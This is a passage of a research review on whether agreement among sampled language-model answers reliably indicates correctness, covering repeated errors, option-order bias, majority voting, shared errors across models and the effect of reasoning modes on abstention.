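No agreement threshold can stop a wrong answer that every sample gives. Sceptics argue that such errors are common on hard questions and that larger models still make them. Most of their evidence comes from non-reasoning models.

### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the strictest kind of shared error. A model answers a question once by always taking the most likely token, then 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers mean the same thing and are wrong, the model has made a repeated error. Any other wrong answer is a scattered error.

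They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the factual question sets TriviaQA and SciQ. Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Disagreement can therefore flag a smaller share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 30 scattered and 10 repeated errors per hundred questions, disagreement can flag at most three quarters of them. For a larger model that makes 10 of each, the limit is half.

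Tan and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on scattered errors and 0.46 on repeated ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Much of that fall results from how the test selects errors. Repeated errors are by definition those on which the samples agree, so their entropy is close to zero. A right answer's entropy can at best tie with theirs, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC can hardly exceed 0.5. The result does not show how well semantic entropy works on an ordinary mixture of errors.

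The results for other signals are more informative because those signals were not used to choose the errors. When the model was asked whether its own answer was correct, the probability it gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.63, down from 0.76. The AUROC of a small network trained to detect errors from the model's internal state fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Repeated errors seem to resemble correct answers in the model's internal state as well, though not completely.

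Consistent errors are much more common on some sets of questions than on others. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that most errors on TruthfulQA recur when the prompt changes, whereas errors on the medical set Med-HALT are far more random.

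Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report a much higher figure in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, for example with the options reordered or the text paraphrased. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

The same data also support using consistency as a filter. About 90% of all answers scored at least 0.8, and 5.8% of those were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Declining the least consistent tenth would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Zhang and colleagues add that a stricter threshold barely helps, but with four responses to a multiple-choice question, a three-to-one split scores only 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 upwards already requires unanimity. They also varied the question instead of resampling chains,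 so the 60% figure may not hold when the question stays the same.

### An audit of 265,000 samples

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes work by 53 students in a graduate computer science course. The students tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on two hard question sets, GPQA Diamond and AIME. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME has competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The students drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0, 265,000 in total.

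Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and positive if right answers tend to have higher agreement. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. These values are modest, but a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome usually can't reach 1. If half the majority answers are right and no two questions have the same agreement, the maximum is 0.87, reached when every right answer has higher agreement than every wrong one.

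The table shows error rates on GPQA for a system that answers only when agreement is at least 0.8.

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Agreement worked worst for GPT-4.1, where declining almost a quarter of the questions lowered the error rate by only four points. Its average agreement was higher than mini's (0.89 against 0.82), but it was right slightly less often. Changing the prompt did not remove the wrong answers with high agreement. Every student who ran GPT-4.1 got such an answer on the same 28% of the GPQA questions.

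The 48% for GPT-4.1 and the 28% for mini with step-by-step reasoning differ in both model and prompt, and they come from different groups of students. Students who ran both models without asking for reasoning got 48% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for mini. Students who ran mini both ways got 39% without reasoning and 28% with it. Asking for reasoning made high agreement more trustworthy here, although *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning makes errors more consistent.

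The audit's own data also give some support for using agreement. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations, and the 0.8 threshold lowered the error rate in every row of the table. On 50 GPQA questions with mini, agreement's correlation with correctness was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True", though the margins of error were wide. The audit is strong evidence against treating 80% agreement as 80% confidence, but weaker evidence against using agreement to rank answers.

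The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, or when. Ding therefore reran 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than mini's (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right on 48% of questions. But the gap in correlation, 0.35 against 0.41, was well within the margin of error. The rerun supports the claim that GPT-4.1's extra agreement brought no extra accuracy, but does not settle whether agreement ranks GPT-4.1's answers less accurately than mini's.

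A smaller check on Claude models gave mixed results. With ten samples per question, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, compared with 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet's correlation was 0.74, higher than any in the main audit. These models reason internally, so their results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1. Some GPQA questions also appear to have wrong answer keys, which would cause a few right answers to be counted as confident errors.

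### When the order of the options decides the answer

On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree even when the model cannot distinguish the right answer. Suppose it always picks option C in such cases. Fifty samples all give C, and agreement is 1. If a program shuffles the four options before each sample and counts votes by the content of the option, the votes spread over all four and agreement drops to about 0.3.

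Ding tested for this on 48 GPQA questions, chosen so that each letter was correct 12 times. Mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times in each of three option orders, the original and two shuffled ones. Mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though with so few questions these drops are uncertain.

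So part of the agreement on GPQA reflects the position of the answer options. A system answering multiple-choice questions could reduce this problem by shuffling the options between chains, which takes no extra samples. Shuffling would not fix errors that follow the content of the options, which are more worrying.

GPQA's multiple-choice format also inflates agreement, because each question has only three wrong options. GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89 on GPQA but 0.46 on AIME, where there are almost a thousand possible wrong answers. GPQA results therefore probably overstate how often agreement misleads on questions with open answers. But AIME still gives some reason to distrust agreement, because GPT-4.1's majority answer there was right only 17% of the time.

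### When voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, argues that majority voting does worse than a single chain on most hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, both instruction-tuned models not specially trained to reason, each answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna fixed the main predictions before examining 151 of the questions, and those predictions held.

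Yet average accuracy rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If the right answer appears in 10% of a model's chains and loses the vote, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 10% to zero. If it appears in half the chains and wins, voting raises that chance from 50% to 100%. Average accuracy can therefore rise even if voting hurts on more questions than it helps, because the gains can be larger than the losses.

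The headline rates of harm are also little more than the models' error rates. Under this definition, voting harms a question whenever the right answer appears among the 64 samples but loses the vote. Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 63% of questions and Llama's on 69%, and the right answer nearly always appeared at least once.

For declining, the relation between agreement and accuracy matters more. Bahuguna reports it in three bands:

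| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority right | Llama: questions | Llama: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 34% | 79 | 30% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 28% | 84 | 33% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 53% | 35 | 29% |

With a threshold of 0.75, Qwen would answer 30% of the questions and get 47% of those wrong, which is better than the 63% error rate from answering everything but still poor. Llama would answer 18% and get 71% of those wrong, no better than if it answered everything. A single Llama chain was right only slightly more often than a random guess, so agreement among its chains could reveal little knowledge.

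Bahuguna also tried using gates, signals that take little compute, to decide which questions to vote on. The agreement gate sampled eight chains. If at least six gave the same answer, it returned that answer. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64 chains. For both models, its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting with 64 chains. A selector that knew the right answers and chose the best number of chains for each question could have beaten a single chain by roughly 10 to 14 points.

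Bahuguna first attributed the agreement gate's failure to confidence not tracking correctness, but has since withdrawn that explanation and calls the failure unexplained. Part of it seems unsurprising, because when six of eight chains agree, 64 chains will usually produce the same majority answer, so the gate had little chance to change the outcome. The gate also had no option to decline, so its failure is evidence about choosing how many chains to sample, and only the table bears directly on abstention.

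A second gate used the average uncertainty of the model's tokens and failed for a clearer reason. A chain averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Using the answer letter alone did not help, because even in chains that disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next option. The reasoning had apparently already determined the answer, and the uncertainty lay in which chain the model happened to write.

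Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models but could not obtain comparable samples within the budget, so these results apply only to small non-reasoning models.

### Would a second model catch the error?

When one model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

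They used this to build a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small network estimates from the second model's internal state whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from the first model's internal state, with weights chosen on held-out questions. On Llama3.1-8B's repeated errors in SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the second model raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. The size of the second model seemed to matter more than who made it. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, to 0.87 with Qwen2.5-72B and to 0.88 with Llama3.1-70B. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires labelled answers for training and access to the internals of both models.

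Ding's results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. They would have matched 38% of the time by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-4.1 on ten of the 15 questions both got wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on six of 12, which could be chance.

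These findings conflict less than they appear to. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues count all of one model's repeated errors, including those where the other model was right. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half the questions in Ding's set, so by Tan and colleagues' measure Sonnet shared roughly 40% of GPT-4.1's errors, which is still about four times 9.6%. The remaining difference probably comes from the question format and from Tan and colleagues' requirement that every sample from both models agree.

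Larger surveys support Ding on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

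Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula Bay and Yearick use for dependent chains, three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak judges (0.07), and adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so more independent errors do not guarantee the most accurate vote.

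Choosing a model from another family is therefore no guarantee. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. *Do More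 Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that using an auditor from another family did not reduce shared errors.

Even so, a second model can improve decisions about when to decline. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared ten responses from one model with ten from a group of five models, two from each. The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the researchers measured how far a model's responses differed from the whole group's, AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA but only slightly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. At 80% coverage on HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. The method works best when a question has one right answer that the models phrase alike and many wrong ones on which they differ.

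*LLMs as a Jury* found a similar pattern with larger models. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, and their most common answer determined which of 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B was selected. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this method was 57% accurate, compared with 37% for a vote among the 12 solutions. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 33% to 36%, which could be chance. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set with up to ten options. A second model thus seems most useful when there are many possible wrong answers, and least useful when several models have learned the same misconception.

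The votes contain no further information about the errors that remain. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a system for medical questions that measures how much the stated reasons differ when the vote is unanimous. The system also searches for documents that support other answers and has the models answer again after reading them. If they give the same answer, it has stronger support than the original vote could provide, provided the search finds good evidence against wrong answers.

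## Does reasoning make a model's wrong answers agree?

Most of the evidence against agreement as a signal comes from models without special training in reasoning. Reasoning could make the signal better or worse, because a long chain gives a model more chances to catch errors but could also lead every run to the same mistake. In Ding's audit, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made its high-agreement answers more reliable.

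Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot show whether reasoning makes wrong answers agree, because the two models usually also differ in size, training data and training method. Agreement can differ widely even between reasoning models. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 71% of the time for Olmo-3-Think-32B and 49% of the time for Qwen3-32B. A fair test needs one model that can answer with and without reasoning. Bahuguna tried this with a hosted model, but the provider accepted the instruction to turn reasoning off without applying it.

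### One model in two modes

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026), Asaad Althoubi of Oklahoma State University ran the test on models with downloadable weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a setting that turns the long reasoning chain on or off. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes with the same weights, prompts, sampling settings and grading program. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, with problems taken from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Four comparison models bring the total to 74,944 samples.

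Even with reasoning off, the models wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with it on. The study therefore compares long reasoning with short worked solutions, and does not show what happens when a model answers immediately.

The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem are the same. If n of the samples are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular answer a, then

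collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

with the sum running over the distinct wrong answers. Suppose three of eight samples are right and five are wrong. If the wrong ones split 4 and 1, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4), or 0.6, and the wrong answer wins the vote by four to three. If they split 2, 1, 1 and 1, the index is 2/20, or 0.1, and the right answer wins by three to two. The model is right equally often in both cases.

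### Fewer errors, but more of them agree

The table gives the average collision index in each mode, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

| Questions | Model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Under half right, reasoning on | Under half right, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
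| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

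Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference, the index would rise in all ten by chance about once in a thousand tries. That figure overstates the certainty, because the comparisons share the same five question sets and use two models from one family. Althoubi prefers the more cautious reading that the index rose for both model sizes on all five sets.

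The two modes also get different problems wrong. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 25 problems with reasoning on and to 117 with it off. The 25 are presumably harder, and hard problems might lead to shared errors in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that had at least two wrong answers in both modes. Nine of the ten combinations had enough such problems, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.124.

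Only three of those nine differences have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero (the paper's text gives four, but its table shows three), and all three are on multiple-choice questions. Because the individual differences are imprecise, the evidence is their consistent direction.

On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. Althoubi presents this as the same loss of diversity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracy figures imply about 170 wrong samples with reasoning on and 620 with it off, and a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors scatter just as widely.

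How often wrong answers agree depends heavily on the type of question. With reasoning on, two wrong answers matched about three quarters of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only a fifth to a quarter of the time on AIME, which has hard problems and no answer choices.

The habit of favoring certain answer positions, which Ding found on multiple-choice questions, could also make wrong answers match. Althoubi argues that such a habit comes from the weights and the prompt, which are the same in both modes. A long chain could still strengthen or weaken the habit, so this argument does not quite rule it out. However, Ku (2026) found in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of eight reasoning models, so position is probably not the main cause.

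Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The evidence for this drop is stronger than the evidence for the rise in collisions, because each of the ten comparisons is statistically significant on its own.

The study's figures suggest that reasoning makes matching errors less common overall, even though they make up a larger share of the errors that remain. On GPQA, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 100 of the 198 problems with reasoning on and to 135 with it off. If two wrong answers were picked at random for each of those problems, they would match on about 77 problems with reasoning and 88 without it. The same calculation gives fewer matches with reasoning in all nine combinations for which the study reports counts.

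These effects seem to cancel in majority voting. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed a quarter of the errors for both the four reasoning models and the four others, counting each Qwen3 mode as a model. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models started at about 96% and had far less room to improve. An earlier version of the paper treated this threefold difference as a real effect, but Althoubi withdrew the claim.

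Voting may work slightly less well for reasoning models on the hardest problems. When right answers were present but in the minority, they won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. This difference would be expected if reasoning models' errors concentrate on the same answers, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### What this does to the decision to decline

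For a system that declines when chains disagree, the question is whether agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones. It did so slightly less well with reasoning on:

| Model size | MATH-500, reasoning on | MATH-500, reasoning off | Other four sets, reasoning on | Other four sets, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| 32B | 0.939 | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.893 |

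The figures are AUROCs, and all are high enough to be useful. The gap on the other four sets may partly reflect the mix of questions. With reasoning off, the models got most AIME problems wrong and their answers were scattered, so these are easy to rank below answers to easier questions. In the study's summary over all five sets, the gap is only about 0.01 for either model size.

The loss on MMLU-Pro is more worrying. Agreement's AUROC fell from 0.85 with reasoning off to 0.72 with it on for the 8B model, and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the 32B model. Althoubi reports that no single benchmark clearly separates the two modes, but the 8B model's confidence intervals on MMLU-Pro do not overlap. On GPQA, agreement's AUROC was about the same in both modes.

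Even if reasoning lowers the AUROC of agreement, users can receive a smaller share of wrong answers because the model makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a model without reasoning gets 70 of 100 questions right, and an agreement threshold lets through 60 right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. With reasoning, the model gets 85 right, and the threshold lets through 76 right answers and 6 of the 15 wrong ones. The threshold catches 60% of the errors instead of 80%, but selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, falls from 9% to 7%, and coverage rises from 66% to 82%.

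No other signal in the study did better than agreement overall. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting each chain's vote by a measure of confidence, on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote picked a different answer from the plain vote in only 1.5% of cases, and was right in 56% of those.

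Those tests concern which answer to give, not when to decline. Althoubi's result is more relevant to declining. A fitted combination of six signals, including agreement, ranked answers no better than agreement alone on the four sets not used to fit it. This does not conflict with the gains Gu and colleagues got from weighted votes, because their weights came from a separate, larger model.

Response length came closest to agreement as a signal on open mathematics problems, where shorter responses were more often right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on these problems, compared with 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, length worked equally well for reasoning and non-reasoning models. But on unfamiliar sets it lost accuracy in all eight models, and it lost more than agreement did. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for the 8B model on MATH-500,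 but this fell to 0.47 when Althoubi removed the effect of length.

A higher probability assigned to an answer may even indicate that the answer is less likely to be correct. In the combination of signals fitted for the 8B model, this probability had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on. The combination also included agreement and length, so the negative weight reflects the probability's effect after accounting for them and does not show that a high probability alone suggests an error.

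### How lucky guesses limit the signal

Even a perfect measure of a model's knowledge would have an AUROC below 1 on multiple-choice questions, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy a is then

a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

A signal could at best rank every known answer above every wrong one. It cannot tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those comparisons come out right half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

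K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of four-option GPQA questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew 18% of the answers and guessed another 20.5% correctly, so more than half of its right answers were luck. Those lucky guesses put the ceiling on AUROC at 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor against that ceiling than against 1. All 16 multiple-choice results in the study are below their ceilings.

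Althoubi also argues that reasoning weakens agreement as a signal on GPQA, but this argument depends entirely on the ceiling. For the 8B model, the measured AUROC is 0.74 with reasoning on or off, while the ceiling is 0.90 with it on and 0.84 with it off, so agreement falls further short of the ceiling with reasoning on.

The ceiling also depends on the model's guesses being right as often as chance. Partial knowledge, such as ruling out two of the four options, would lower the ceiling, as Althoubi points out. A misconception would raise it, because a model drawn to a wrong option is right less often than a random guesser, so more of its right answers must come from knowledge. Since the study found that wrong answers concentrate, the ceiling is better treated as a rough guide than as a strict limit.

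### Why long chains might reach the same error

Training is one possible cause. Reinforcement learning rewards any line of reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and the model may come to favor a few of them. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BODHI*, using models trained first to imitate a stronger model's solutions and then by reinforcement learning to give correct answers.

The researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems and merged steps with the same meaning to form trees. At each fork, they compared the probabilities a model gave to each continuation. Models trained by reinforcement learning had stronger preferences than models trained only by imitation. This was true both for continuations with different meanings and for different wordings of the same step, so reinforcement learning narrowed the models' choice of steps as well as their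 wording.

Saha and colleagues confirmed the result by sampling 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and grouping them by meaning. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of groups by about two for Qwen3-8B and eight for Gemma-3-12B. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) likewise reports that GRPO lowered three measures of diversity for a small Qwen2.5 model on all six sets of mathematics problems.

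A model that tries fewer routes does not necessarily make more errors. When Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step into a partial solution, models trained by reinforcement learning reached the right answer more often than those trained by imitation, by 4 to 7 percentage points for three models and 29 points for a fourth. In mazes, they were also more likely to turn back from a dead end. But when the researchers blocked illegal moves, the imitation-trained Qwen3-8B solved 63% of mazes and the reinforcement-trained version 39%. Without blocking, the reinforcement-trained version had done better (13% against 8%). It seems to have learned the rules better but to have tried fewer of the valid paths.

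This evidence fits the rise in collisions but does not fully explain it. The trees contain only correct solutions, so they do not show whether wrong chains converge. The two modes in Althoubi's study also share the same weights, and therefore the same training. Reinforcement learning could explain the difference between them only if it narrowed the long chains more than the short solutions, which nobody has tested directly.

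Another possible cause is early commitment, where a model settles on an answer well before its chain ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In three reasoning models with 14 to 26 billion parameters, the final answer usually emerged in a single step, on average near the middle of the chain. The position of that step varied by model, from 13–23% of the way through for Gemma 4 to 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

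Text after that point had little influence on the answer, even when the model appeared to recheck its work. Changing a fifth of the numbers in this later text left gpt-oss-20b's answers to AIME problems unchanged 95% of the time, compared with 61% when the changes came before the point of commitment. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer.

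A chain that has committed to a wrong answer is unlikely to correct it, but chains share an error only if they commit to the same wrong answer. Some evidence suggests that they consider the same candidates. When Scalena and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's chains on the same MATH-500 problem, the sets of answers it tried and abandoned had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. However, they kept only chains in which reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, so they mostly observed successful reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) provides evidence on wrong answers from a model that reasons about images. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, but a wrong one had overtaken it after a quarter of the chain and stayed ahead to the end.

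In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) describe the result as a few "basins", each containing the chains that reach one answer. They conclude that the chains are not independent, which seems to contradict Bay and Yearick. The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "independent", because runs that do not influence one another can still produce the same few answers.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

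No one appears to have repeated the collision test with another model that can switch reasoning on and off. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) comes closest. It had Qwen3-8B choose moves in tic-tac-toe and three variants, with and without reasoning, and sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Reasoning reduced the variety of moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model almost always chose the same move in both modes. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

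Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a weak preference and that reasoning repeatedly reinforces it. This would also explain shared errors, since a weak preference for a wrong answer would grow too. But they measured the variety of all moves, good and bad. Also, only eight of the 24 comparisons used the original model in both modes, while the other 16 used versions fine-tuned separately for each mode.

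Althoubi's comparison of eight models partly supports the idea that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers agree. Before seeing all the results, Althoubi predicted that the reasoning models would have a collision index above 0.45 on MATH-500 and the others would fall below it, and this held for all eight. The pattern had exceptions on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where a Gemma model without reasoning training sometimes had a higher index than an Olmo reasoning model. Of 16 predictions recorded in advance, four failed and one held only in part. One of the failed predictions was that agreement's AUROC on GPQA would fall by about 0.07 with reasoning off, but it barely changed.

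In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition mathematics problems to three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They took a vote among 16 chains and then sampled eight more. When the vote was wrong, the new chains usually disagreed, and in 60% of cases no answer got five of the eight votes. At least five chains repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and all eight did in 8%.

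Their figures also show what would happen if a system answered only when enough of the new chains confirmed the vote:

| New chains that must confirm the vote | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22% |
| 5 of 8 | 77% | 9% |
| 6 of 8 | 69% | 8% |
| 7 of 8 | 60% | 5% |
| 8 of 8 | 48% | 4% |

This result supports using agreement as a signal on problems with open answers, although the wrong votes came from only 57 different problems and the lowest error rates are uncertain. Ma and Zhang did not run the models without reasoning, so their results do not show whether reasoning made the shared errors more common.

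They also asked the same models to write programs that compute the answer. When the vote was wrong, at least five of eight programs repeated the wrong answer in 11% of cases, compared with 31% for new reasoning chains, partly because many programs produced no usable answer. But at least five programs agreed on a different answer in 20% of cases, compared with 4.5% for new chains. Some shared errors may therefore depend on how the model approaches the problem.

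Larger models have been given only parts of the test. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) ran the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in both modes. It found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. According to Althoubi, the study drew one response per question, which is too few to measure agreement.

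Ku turned reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points. Voting over five samples made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of any of the eight reasoning models tested, as one would expect if their errors repeat. But GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly, which leaves about a dozen errors, too few to show how often wrong answers match. Measuring this in such models will require much harder questions, preferably open-ended, and many samples of each with reasoning on and off.

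## Does longer reasoning produce more confident wrong answers?

Althoubi's comparison turned reasoning on or off, but many current models also let a user choose how long they reason. Longer reasoning could help a model recognize that it lacks an answer, or it could lead the model to justify a guess. Studies of this question rarely measure confidence as a number. They usually let the model decline, so a wrong answer counts as confident in the sense that the model gave it instead of saying "I don't know".

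The evidence looks different for facts a model happens not to know and for questions that nobody could answer as posed.

### Facts the model does not know

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to search. SimpleQA covers single obscure facts, FACTS Parametric reflects what ordinary users ask, and FRAMES requires combining several facts. The prompt told most models to answer only if they were sure. The prompts for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 omitted this instruction because those models declined more than 80% of questions when given it.

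Six of the models can also answer with little or no reasoning. The table gives their SimpleQA results with reasoning off and with a small amount of it. Right and wrong answers are shown as shares of all questions, and each model declined the rest.

| Model | Right, off | Wrong, off | Selective risk, off | Right, on | Wrong, on | Selective risk, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 25% | 55% | 41% | 15% | 26% |
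| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 82% | 85% | 22% | 41% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 70% | 22% | 48% | 68% |
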